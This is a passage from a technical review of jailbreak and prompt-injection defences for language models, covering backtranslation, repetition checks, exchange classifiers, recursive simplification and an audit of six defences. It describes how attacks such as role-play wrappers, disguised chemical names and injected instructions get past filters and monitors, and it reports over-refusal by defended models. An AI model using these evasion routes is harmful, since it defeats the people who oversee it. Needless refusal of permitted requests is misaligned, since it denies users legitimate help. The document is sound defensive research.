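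A model may decide an easy case correctly at once, so an early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless. The researchers therefore also tested what the reasoning changed. Once they had fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different decisions. Some of the reasoning appeared to shift from compliance towards refusal or back, but 71–92% of these shifts had no significant effect on the outcome.

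Turning reasoning on or off did not change the usual decision for 70–97% of prompts. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Three became more compliant overall, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Inserting safety reminders into the reasoning had a similar effect. In Olmo 3 7B, one such method cut the ASR from 71% to 33% but raised the over-refusal rate from 21% to 45%.

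Larger models may use their reasoning better, but they have this problem too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 15 models including large commercial ones, models refuse harmful aims stated outright far more reliably than aims they must infer. More reasoning effort helps but doesn't close the gap.

### What a separate step would still add

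That gap is the best argument for a separate intent step. If a model is better at refusing requests it reads than requests it infers, a system can have it write down the request it infers, then present that as a new prompt. The SRD-GUARD results support this approach, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted many more attacks when the system also used simplified prompts that the same model had written.

Naming the intent would probably help most if the intent were judged outside the original conversation. In Intention Analysis, the same model names the intent and answers the prompt, with the attacker's text in its context both times. If a fresh judge received only the stated intent, the jailbreak wrapper could influence it only by distorting that statement. Such a judge would also work with a small target model whose reasoning is unreliable.

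Like simplification, this arrangement discards the user's stated purpose, whether it is genuine or false. The judge could consult the original prompt in doubtful cases, but a false purpose helps an attacker most in those same cases.

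## Inferring the request from the model's answer

SENTINEL uses the target model's unfinished answer to find the important parts of the prompt. *Backtranslation*, which Wang, Bai and colleagues proposed, instead infers the request from the answer alone. If the target model refuses the inferred request, the system refuses the original prompt too. Despite its name, this defence does not translate text between languages, unlike the round-trip translation described earlier.

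### From the answer back to a request

The process has five steps:

1. The target model drafts an answer, $O = M(S)$. If the draft is a refusal, the system returns a fixed refusal message and stops.
2. An inference model $B$ reads the draft and guesses the request behind it, $S' = B(O)$. Its instructions are to give the most harmful request if several would fit.
3. The system checks whether $S'$ could plausibly have led to $O$. If not, it returns the draft and stops.
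4. The target model answers the inferred request, $O' = M(S')$.
5. If $O'$ is a refusal, the system returns the fixed refusal message. Otherwise it returns the original draft.

The user never sees $S'$ or $O'$. Unlike with paraphrasing, a legitimate user whose prompt passes gets an answer to their own wording. The refusal message is always the same, so an attacker can't tell from it which step produced it.

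The third step exists because $B$ sometimes infers a request that doesn't match the draft, and a user could then lose a good answer over something they never asked. The check measures how likely the target model would be to write the draft in reply to $S'$:

$$l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_M(O_i \mid S', O_1, \ldots, O_{i-1})$$

Here $O_i$ is the $i$-th token of the draft, and $N$ is 150. The system discards $S'$ if $l$ is at or below a threshold $\gamma$, which the researchers set to −2.0. With natural logarithms, that is a typical probability of about 0.14 per token. If the draft explained how to install malware but $B$ inferred a request for a cake recipe, the draft's tokens would be far less probable than that, and the system would discard the inferred request.

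The filter needs the target model's token probabilities, so the researchers used it only on open models. They chose the threshold by testing PAIR attacks on Vicuna. The defence success rate (DSR) was 94% at a threshold of −2.0, the same as with no filter, and 90% at −1.0.

When the filter rejects an inferred request, the user receives the draft. This protects legitimate users but can let harmful drafts through. If a jailbreak makes the model answer in a very unusual style, the draft may look improbable as a reply to the plain request, and the filter could discard a correct inference.

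### Why start from the answer

An attacker writes the whole prompt but controls the answer only indirectly, through the target model. The answer also has to contain something useful to the attacker, which limits how far it can stray from the real request. Adversarial suffixes and role-play instructions don't normally reappear in the answer. $B$ therefore works from text that the attacker didn't write, which should make it harder to steer than a rewriter that reads the prompt.

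The other argument for backtranslation is that the target model only needs to be able to refuse plain harmful requests. Wang, Bai and colleagues also had each target model rate the harmfulness of its own answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2 and Vicuna rated most answers to ordinary prompts as unethical or illegal, so only a rating of 10 could count as a warning. On Vicuna, which judged harmful text poorly but could still refuse a blunt request, this check had a DSR of 12% to 32% against three kinds of attack, while backtranslation had a DSR of 94% to 98%.

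In one example, the plain request was for a plan to steal from a charity. The attack prompt turned this into a heist story with the model as the criminal in charge, and GPT-3.5 wrote the plan. SmoothLLM's random typos left the story readable, and a paraphrase reworded the criminal role but kept it. GPT-3.5 complied with both the altered prompt and the paraphrase. Backtranslation inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from the draft answer, and GPT-3.5 refused that request.

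The inferred request doesn't mention a charity because the attack prompt had replaced the charity with an unnamed target. Backtranslation recovered the kind of help the model had given, not the attacker's exact request $S_0$, but this was enough for a refusal.

The same shift affects the detective prompt. The system no longer has to decide whether the detective is real, only whether the model has written instructions that it would refuse to give on request. Claiming to be a detective therefore doesn't change the result, even when the claim is true.

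### Results against static attacks

The tests used 50 harmful requests, and Vicuna-13B inferred the requests. The three target models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the DSR. PAP is a set of prompts that use persuasion, and earlier sections describe the other attacks.

| Attack | Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
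|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Suffix | Llama 2 13B | 66% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Suffix | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 92% | 84% | 98% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 13B | 64% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| PAIR | Vicuna-13B | 8% | 76% | 80% | 94% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 64% | 72% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 13B | 40% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
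| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 4% | 24% | 30% | 96% |
| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 20% | 38% | 70% |

Backtranslation's advantage was largest against AutoDAN's long role prompts on Vicuna. A paraphrase preserves the role, but backtranslation's inference model does not receive it. On Llama 2, which had better safety training, the simpler defences were nearly as good.

The researchers also put ten fixed, handwritten prefixes in front of the requests to Vicuna. Backtranslation's DSR was above 90% for all ten. For one of them, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM both did worse than no defence. The paper gives no reason, but rewording may have removed cues that triggered refusals, as it seems to have done for the plain unsafe questions in XSTest.

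Small differences in the table mean little, because each request counts for two percentage points and the paper reports both 96% and 92% for the same combination of models against AutoDAN. SmoothLLM also used only three copies of each prompt, although its best results in Robey and colleagues' tests needed more than six.

For every attack except PAP, the researchers used the generous scoring rule described in the first section, which counted even a response that GPT-4 rated 9 out of 10 for harmfulness as a successful defence. For PAP, they used a scale of 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as a jailbreak. This rule is much stricter and may explain part of the drop to 70%.

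Some of the protection may also have come from a keyword filter within the defence. The system treats a draft as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". If a harmful answer warned that the act is illegal, the system would therefore skip the inference step and return a refusal. The same rule would block a harmless answer about what the law forbids. The experiments don't show how often either happened.

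A simpler defence, showing the model one example of a refusal before each prompt, did better than backtranslation in some cases. With this defence, GPT-3.5 had a DSR of 98% against PAIR and 90% against PAP, compared with 88% and 70% for backtranslation. The example helped Vicuna much less, with a DSR of 22% against AutoDAN.

### Answers that conceal the request

Backtranslation depends on three conditions, each of which can fail separately: the answer has to be readable, the inference has to be right, and the target model has to refuse the inferred request.

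Wang, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their inference model, $B$, may be unable to read answers written in a cipher. A readable answer can also retain some of the wrapper. If the target model describes how "the culprit" probably got malware onto a victim's computer, $B$ might infer a question about investigating fraud, which the target model would answer again. The instruction to choose the most harmful request makes this less likely, but it can also lead $B$ to infer a harmful request from an innocent answer.

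Other answers contain nothing harmful to detect. A fake product review reads like a real one, so it suggests an ordinary request for a review. Only the prompt shows that the user wanted to deceive customers.

The last condition, which repeats the third premise, applies only to the target model. The inference model needs no safety training, and the results changed little when GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 replaced Vicuna in that role.

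### Asking the model to repeat its answer

*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) removes the inference step and asks the target model to repeat its own draft. A model with safety training copies a harmless draft almost exactly but tends to refuse to repeat a harmful one.

To tell the two apart, the system uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It classes the draft as harmful if

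$$\text{BLEU}(O, \text{REPEAT}(O)) < t$$

where $t$ is a threshold that the defender chooses. On Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.95 for harmless drafts and 0.44 for harmful ones. The model doesn't have to repeat the whole draft, since the first 60 tokens separated the two groups at least as well.

Zhang, Zhang and Foerster give two reasons why repetition should work. First, a model writes one token at a time and tends to continue once it has started agreeing to a request, so reading the finished draft gives it a second chance to refuse. Second, refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful text rather than label it, so a question such as "Is this harmful?" falls outside its training.

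They compared the two tasks on 484 harmful answers and 552 harmless ones. With both set to detect 90% of the harmful answers, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones when it classified them and 2.0% when it repeated them. This supports the second reason and fits Vicuna's failure to rate its own answers in the backtranslation tests.

A false alarm rate of 2% is still high for a public service. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the system would flag about 22 harmless conversations for each harmful one it caught. Repetition also failed with Mistral 7B, which had no safety training. In four of five tests, detecting 90% of the harmful answers meant flagging every harmless one.

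PARDEN doesn't infer a request, so it avoids the risk of inferring the wrong one. But its prompt, "repeat this text", is unusual, while backtranslation gives the model a plain request of the kind its refusal training covered. The two papers used different tests, so their figures don't show which method works better.

Both methods miss the fake review. Llama 2 repeated a fake review faithfully, and Zhang, Zhang and Foerster question whether this counts as a failure, because the user could have claimed to want a genuine review and received the same text. They considered adding a separate check on the prompt. If each check wrongly flags a share $b$ of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent, the two together wrongly flag $2b - b^2$. A false-positive rate of 2% would rise to almost 4%, to catch a type of attack that made up only 4 of their 520 harmful prompts.

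### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Separate checks on the prompt and the answer can also both miss an attack whose harm appears only when the two are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The first version still reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

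Some attackers got past the answer classifier by having the model use harmless names for dangerous chemicals. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't process the prompt where the attacker defined the term. This trick would probably defeat backtranslation too, since the inferred request would use the same harmless term.

Such disguises can make the answer worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of very difficult science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised its answers. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

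Cunningham and colleagues replaced the prompt classifier with an *exchange classifier*. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of that prompt, in small batches as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through. They trained it on artificial conversations based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

This gives up the isolation that motivated backtranslation, because it exposes the classifier to the attacker's text. Unlike a rewriter, a classifier that outputs only a score can't be tricked into carrying out the request, but an attacker can still mislead it. In return, the classifier has the context it needs to interpret a disguised answer.

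The researchers tested the exchange classifier by paying people to look for jailbreaks that worked on most of eight weapons-related questions. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, so the difference could be due to chance. The new classifier was also a larger model than the old answer classifier, and the whole system cost 50% more to run. The result fits the argument for reading both texts together, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of doing so.

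The production version reduces the compute needed by using two stages. A *probe*, a small classifier that uses very little compute and takes the target model's internal activity as input, checks every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of them to a separate language model that reads the text, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

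### Safeguards on commercial models in 2026

Large developers have since used classifiers as one of several layers of protection. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check requests and outputs for dangerous cybersecurity work during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

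OpenAI describes similar protection for GPT-5.6, also from 2026. The system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs as the model writes them, while other checks look for patterns across conversations. The cybersecurity safeguards on the most capable version block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

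These systems classify the conversation directly instead of inferring a plain request from it, but they have the same difficulty with a user's stated purpose. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests can look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It therefore intends its Fable 5 classifiers to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Reading the answer alongside the prompt doesn't verify the detective's identity, which requires evidence from outside the conversation.

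Anthropic also has Claude assess conversations after it has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a short instruction after each response prompts Claude to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed.

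Llama 2 did badly at a similar task when PARDEN's designers tried it, but Claude was trained specifically for this one. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* ("Every chat must pass a secret review"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that Claude learned first from example assessments written by a stronger model and then through reinforcement learning. Across four model sizes, the share of harmful conversations detected rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Training and scale can apparently overcome much of the weakness that PARDEN's use of repetition was meant to avoid.

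Anthropic uses self-assessment for monitoring, not blocking. According to the same report, blocking answers live with it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed attackers which wording to change.

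## Recursive simplification

Researchers use the word "recursive" for three different defences. Only *repeated simplification* takes a simplified prompt and simplifies it again, until nothing more can be removed. *Prompt regeneration* infers which prompt would have produced the model's draft answer, and checks that prompt instead of the user's. *Recursive splitting* cuts a long input into parts and checks each one in a separate model call.

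### A "recursive" framework with one pass

Li, Bagchi and Wang, whose paper brought recursion and prompt simplification together, use prompt regeneration. They wanted a defence that would work against new attacks without expensive training or worse answers. Their method resembles backtranslation. The model drafts an answer, then lists the questions most likely to have led to it. This reduces the prompt to a simple "dummy question", and the user gets the draft only if that question is safe. The method makes a single pass and does not simplify the dummy question further.

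Li, Bagchi and Wang implemented this as instructions given to ChatGPT at the start of a conversation, rather than as a system with separate model calls. The final version tells the chatbot to draft a response without showing it, work out the prompt that would most likely produce that response, and decide whether it would answer that prompt without the instructions. If it would, it gives the original response. Otherwise, it gives a fixed refusal. The instructions also tell the chatbot not to become too cautious and to ignore any attempt to delete them.

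Unlike backtranslation, recursive simplification has the weakness of keeping every step hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models in these trials, have no separate space for reasoning before they reply. If they don't write the draft down, there may be no draft to work back from, and they may just be judging the original prompt with a reminder to be careful. The wrapper also stays in the conversation throughout.

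### What the trials found

The evidence consists of informal trials with jailbreaks that the researchers wrote themselves or found online. They repeated some tests because ChatGPT's replies varied, but they report no success rates. They say the final version stopped most of the jailbreaks they tried, and that they found no jailbreak that the ordinary chatbot caught but the modified one missed.

An early version told the chatbot to reply "Negative" whenever the check failed. For some jailbreaks, ChatGPT gave its usual refusal instead, which suggests its existing safety training had stopped the prompt. For others, it ignored the instructions and answered. Hypothetical scenarios still often worked against this version. The final version replaced "Negative" with a message much like ChatGPT's standard refusal, so one can no longer tell whether the check contributed to a refusal.

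The instructions made the chatbot refuse harmless questions too, such as how to juggle knives. Even the final version refused "How do I buy a gun?", although it usually answered "How do I legally purchase a firearm?" The two questions call for nearly the same information, so the chatbot was still reacting to wording that the method should have made less important. GPT-4o also sometimes rejected the instructions, apparently taking them for a jailbreak, and the added warning against too much caution may have been the cause.

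The modified chatbot was especially weak against a long series of adversarial prompts. This may be because each answer in the series reveals only part of what the attacker wants, so each dummy question looks harmless on its own. Forgetting the instructions is an unlikely cause, since the researchers found that ChatGPT followed them more closely later in a conversation.

### What repeated simplification would involve

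A defence that really repeated the simplification would need a rewriter, a stopping rule and a judge. Starting from the user's prompt $S$, the rewriter $R$ produces a sequence of versions:

$$T_0 = S, \qquad T_{n+1} = R(T_n)$$

The stopping rule sets the last round, $N$. It might stop when a version barely differs from the one before, or after a fixed number of rounds. The judge gives each version a risk score $h(T_n)$, and the system blocks the prompt if

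$$\max_{0 \le n \le N} h(T_n) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the blocking threshold. The judge has to score every version because the plainest statement of a request may appear in the middle of the sequence and disappear later.

This invented example shows how that can happen with a harmless request:

| Round | Text | What the rewriter removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I'm writing a play set at a radio station. In one scene, a retired baker takes calls, and a listener asks how to make a birthday cake for her nephew, who is allergic to nuts. Write the baker's reply. | |
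| 1 | A baker on a radio show tells a caller how to make a birthday cake for her nephew, who is allergic to nuts. Write the reply. | The play |
| 2 | Explain how to make a birthday cake for someone with a nut allergy. | The radio show, the baker and the caller |
| 3 | Explain how to make a birthday cake. | The allergy |

Two rounds of simplification remove the nested stories and leave a plain request. The third round also removes the allergy, perhaps because the rewriter treats it as just another detail about the nephew, and this changes what a safe answer would be. Simplifying until the text stops changing would therefore go past the best version, which came after the second round.

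The same drift could affect a safety decision in either direction. A rewriter could drop the owner's permission from a question about testing a computer's security, making a legitimate request look criminal. It could also broaden "malware" to "software", making a harmful request look ordinary. If each round kept an essential qualification nine times in ten, it would survive five rounds only 59% of the time. A system that used the simplified versions only for judging, and answered the original prompt if it passed, would at least preserve the baker's scene.

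Repeating a perfect simplifier would change nothing, because its first output would already be the plain request and $R(R(S))$ would equal $R(S)$. Extra rounds can help only when the first doesn't fully simplify the prompt. In that case, the attacker has less control over the second round, because it works from the rewriter's words instead of the attacker's. SRD-GUARD's five rewrites all start from the original prompt and lack this advantage, but a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the others. In a sequence, later rounds can't restore what an earlier one lost. *DefenseComposer* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that use several defences in a row, where paraphrasing can change the wording that a later check relies on.

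### Knowing when to stop

*CASHEWS* (2026) prepares suspicious software packages for inspection by a language model. Malicious code often has several layers of disguise, so the program decodes one layer at a time until it finds nothing more it can decode or reaches a limit. A prompt hidden under several encodings could be decoded the same way. Simplifying plain prose has no natural end point, because a language model can nearly always find another way to reword a sentence.

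Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a model paraphrases its own output 15 times. The texts tended to alternate between two versions rather than settling on one, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers measured this as 1 minus the average edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between texts two rounds apart. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on English sentences, and the pattern persisted when the researchers switched models between rounds or made the output more random.

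Repeatedly asking a model to clarify a paragraph, a task closer to simplification, also gave a score of 0.83. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the cycles to tasks that a model can reverse, because the old wording is a good paraphrase of the new one. Removing a story is harder to reverse, so simplification might settle more readily, but they didn't test this. A cautious stopping rule would compare each version with the last two and limit the number of rounds.

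### How meaning drifts

Experiments on ordinary text show that the drift in the cake example is a realistic concern. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models of seven to nine billion parameters translate or rephrase documents up to 100 times. In one chain of translations between English and Thai, the original news item described a lorry driver being fined because his load had fallen onto a car. By the tenth round, it described a bus being fined, and by the hundredth, a small car being compensated. The models also lost facts when rephrasing in English, even though they were told to preserve the full meaning.

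A defence would use far fewer rounds, but even a few can remove small qualifications. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether rewriting changed how certain a statement sounded. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. The radiology sentences had about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific findings, which may have left more to remove in later rounds.

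These were medical and scientific texts rather than jailbreaks, and a word like "possibly" has a different function from a user's statement of purpose. Still, both can be short phrases that change the meaning of the surrounding text. Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other constraints, reduced the distortion of scientific findings, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the level of certainty. Making the output less random had mixed effects. Mohamed and colleagues found that it preserved more facts, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it increased the changes in certainty.

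### Repeated cleaning of documents

The closest working system to repeated simplification protects agents against prompt injection. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, introduce Soft Instruction Control (SIC), which cleans documents and other outside data before the agent reads them. It works on the text as follows:

1. It adds a harmless control instruction, about cleaning windows, to the end of the text.
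2. A rewriter masks, rephrases or deletes every instruction it finds, including the control. The system can repeat these two steps.
3. If the control instruction survives, the system assumes that the attack has interfered with the rewriter and halts.
4. A detector looks for remaining instructions in the whole text and, optionally, in separate pieces. The system halts if the detector finds any, and otherwise passes the cleaned text to the agent.

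The paper's introduction describes a loop that continues until the text is clean, but the method runs a fixed number of rewrites with no checks between them. Walter and colleagues fixed the number so that an attacker couldn't influence it. The same concern applies to repeated simplification, since an attacker might write a prompt that triggers a flexible stopping rule too early.

Walter and colleagues compared one, two and three rewrites with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Extra rewrites generally reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when there was no attack, especially for GPT-4.1-mini. With Qwen3-32B, extra rewrites slightly increased the share completed during an attack. One rewrite had already reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0%, so the comparison couldn't show any further gain in security. They therefore made one rewrite the default,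 even though they had designed the system for several.

Even small changes could disrupt legitimate work. When the rewriter changed a polite request to pay a bill into a statement that the bill could be paid, some agents failed to complete the task.

A stronger attacker, who knew the whole system and adapted each injection to it, succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 49% for the next-best defence and 75% for the undefended agent. Many of the successful injections described a task or situation without giving a direct order. More rewrites wouldn't necessarily stop these, because a rewriter that doesn't recognise a passage as an instruction may leave it unchanged every time.

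### Trying again after a failure

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of extra rounds against jailbreaks, but with a different kind of loop. A classifier first flags prompts that look unsafe. For each flagged prompt, a guard model writes a replacement that summarises the task, lists the risky parts and gives the target model instructions for responding. Another model scores the target's answer for safety. If the score is too low, the guard model writes a new replacement from the original prompt, using the record of what failed.

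The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR, an attack in which a model revises the prompt, on 320 harmful requests. The attack prompts were static.

| Target model | No defence | Up to 1 round | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 41.9% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 53.8% | 9.1% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
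| Mistral 7B | 52.2% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The first round of simplification produced most of the reduction in ASR, and the second removed between about two-fifths and three-quarters of what remained. Differences after the second round amount to a few prompts and may be due to chance. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen-7B, the ASR was higher with five rounds (6.6%) than with one or two (4.4%).

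The gain from the second round may come from retrying rather than from better rewriting. A system that rejects unsafe answers and tries again would improve even if each new attempt were no better than the last. Li, Hou and colleagues don't compare their loop with one that retries without feedback.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of simplifying a jailbreak repeatedly. A fair test would vary only the number of rounds, keeping the rewriter and judge the same. It would also compare, for example, five successive rewrites with five separate rewrites of the original prompt, which need about the same computation.

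### RLM-JB: splitting a prompt into parts

Recursive splitting addresses long inputs rather than disguised ones. A model may miss a harmful passage in the middle of a long document, or fail to connect instructions in different places. *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) proposes RLM-JB, a detector for user prompts, retrieved documents and tool outputs. Shavit works for Silverfort, a security vendor with a commercial interest in such products.

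The name comes from *recursive language models*, a design in which a root model writes and runs code to examine an input and calls other models, the workers, on parts of it. RLM-JB has four stages:

1. **Transforming the input.** The system tidies the spacing and decodes text that appears to be in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. The paper's formal description includes no other encoding.
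2. **Splitting it.** Text of under 200 characters stays whole. The system divides longer text at paragraph breaks or, if there are none, into pieces of up to 1,200 characters.
3. **Checking the pieces.** A worker model reads each piece separately and labels it malicious or safe. It also gives a confidence score, the signs of attack it found and an explanation. Such signs include orders to ignore earlier instructions, attempts to impose a persona and attempts to misuse tools.
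4. **Combining the results.** One malicious piece is enough to flag the whole input. Fixed rules can then change the verdict, for example if the full text contains signs of weapon instructions or appears to be reporting on a crime.

The paper describes the splitting and combining in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the pieces overlap and the root model links clues from several of them. In the appendix, the pieces are consecutive and don't overlap, and the system only checks whether any worker found a piece malicious. The appendix version could miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately, which is one of the attacks the design is meant to catch.

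Flagging an entire input because of one piece also makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If a worker wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, a harmless document of 20 pieces would have a 9.5% chance of being blocked. The system could also miss harmful inputs, because it counts a piece as safe if it can't interpret the worker's reply.

Shavit tested three models with 400 attacks in the style of AutoDAN and 200 harmless prompts written by a language model:

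| Model used for checking | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

The paper labels the detection rate "ASR", so a high ASR is good here, unlike in most papers. The false alarm rates of 0.5% and 2% represent one and four prompts. Real users' prompts may be harder to classify than artificial ones. In a further test on recent prompt injections from a public catalogue, RLM-JB detected every attack with no false alarms, but Shavit doesn't say how many prompts the test used.

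It is doubtful that the procedure raised GPT-5.2's detection rate by 38 percentage points, as Shavit's baseline of 59.57% without it implies. The baseline's precision of 100% means that every flagged prompt was an attack, which contradicts its false positive rate of 1.67%. 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts also can't produce rates of exactly 59.57% and 1.67%, so the baseline may come from a different set of prompts. Shavit reports no tests with individual stages removed, so it is unclear whether splitting, decoding or the fixed rules made the difference.

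The procedure took up to three times as long as using GPT-5.2 directly, and Shavit suggests running it only on inputs that a detector that uses less compute flags as suspicious. The attacks were not adapted to the procedure.

Splitting a prompt can sometimes do part of a simplifier's job. If a long role-play prompt sets up a character in one paragraph and makes its request several paragraphs later, the worker that receives the request won't receive the character description or any genuine purpose stated in the earlier paragraph. The detective prompt fits into a single piece, so one worker would process the investigator, the fraud and the question about malware together, as an ordinary detector would.

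## Harmful requests with no wrapper to remove

The first premise of simplification, that an attack prompt is a plain harmful request plus something removable, fails for the engineering question about a pyrotechnic charge. The attack prompt $S$ is already almost the same as the plain request $S_0$, so a faithful rewriter returns much the same question:

$$R(S) \approx S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M(R(S)) \approx M(S)$$

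A model that answered the original question will probably answer the rewrite too. An unfaithful rewriter could change the question's meaning and produce a blunt request for help with an explosion. The model might refuse that request, but the user may never have wanted such help.

### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues tested whether existing defences are suited to semantic attacks. Before looking at the results, they wrote down the condition each of six defences depends on and the result they would expect if semantic attacks violated that condition.

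| Defence | What it does | Condition it needs | Prediction if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a vote | The attack sits in a suffix that a few changes break | ASR no lower than with no defence |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a filter on each shortened version | The attack is one continuous stretch at the end | Same ASR however much it deletes |
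| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks 30% of the tokens in seven copies, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote | Filling the gaps restores the request but not the attack | The model restores the attack as well |
| Semantic smoothing | Takes a vote over seven rewrites | Rewrites that keep the meaning break the attack | ASR no lower, with votes nearly all safe or all unsafe |
| Perplexity filtering | Flags improbable text | Attacks are less probable than ordinary text | Almost no detections |
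| Sequential monitor | Adds up harm scores over a conversation | Scores rise once an attack begins | Few alarms, or late ones |

The tests used six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, running on a local computer without the moderation that commercial services add. The researchers collected 100 single-message prompts from more than 40 public sources and wrote some of their own. They tested the sequential monitor separately on conversations. This table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the single-message prompts.

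| Target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
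| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% | 11.5% |

No defence reduced the mean by more than 2.7 percentage points. The more specific predictions also held. Erase-and-Check had the same ASR whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and it classified all the shortened versions of any one prompt the same way. The perplexity detector flagged no prompts in 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

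Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so nearly all the evidence about protection comes from Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single messages, choosing a well-trained model matters more than choosing a defence.

They also report that the defences raised the ASR in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, but some of these increases are probably noise. As the paper describes them, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can make a model less safe. Yet DeepSeek-R1's ASR rose by 11 points with one of them and Gemma's by 5 points with the other, so differences of this size can evidently arise from randomness in the models' answers or from the automated judge. The largest increase, of 14 points for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, had a p-value of about 0.03, but among 30 comparisons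 one or two would have a p-value that low by chance.

### What the rewrites preserved

Semantic smoothing is the most similar of the six to the defences in this report. Across 1,200 conversations, its mean ASR was 16.00%, 2.67 points higher than with no defence. Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 32% and Granite's from 56% to 62.5%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase sometimes puts a request into words that the model hasn't learned to refuse. This would also fit the earlier results on plain unsafe questions.

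They give no significance test for these increases. The test they use elsewhere gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the overall rise, from 80 successes in 600 conversations to 192 in 1,200. The separate rises for Phi-4 and Granite aren't significant either. The audit is therefore good evidence that rewriting didn't help, but weak evidence that it did harm.

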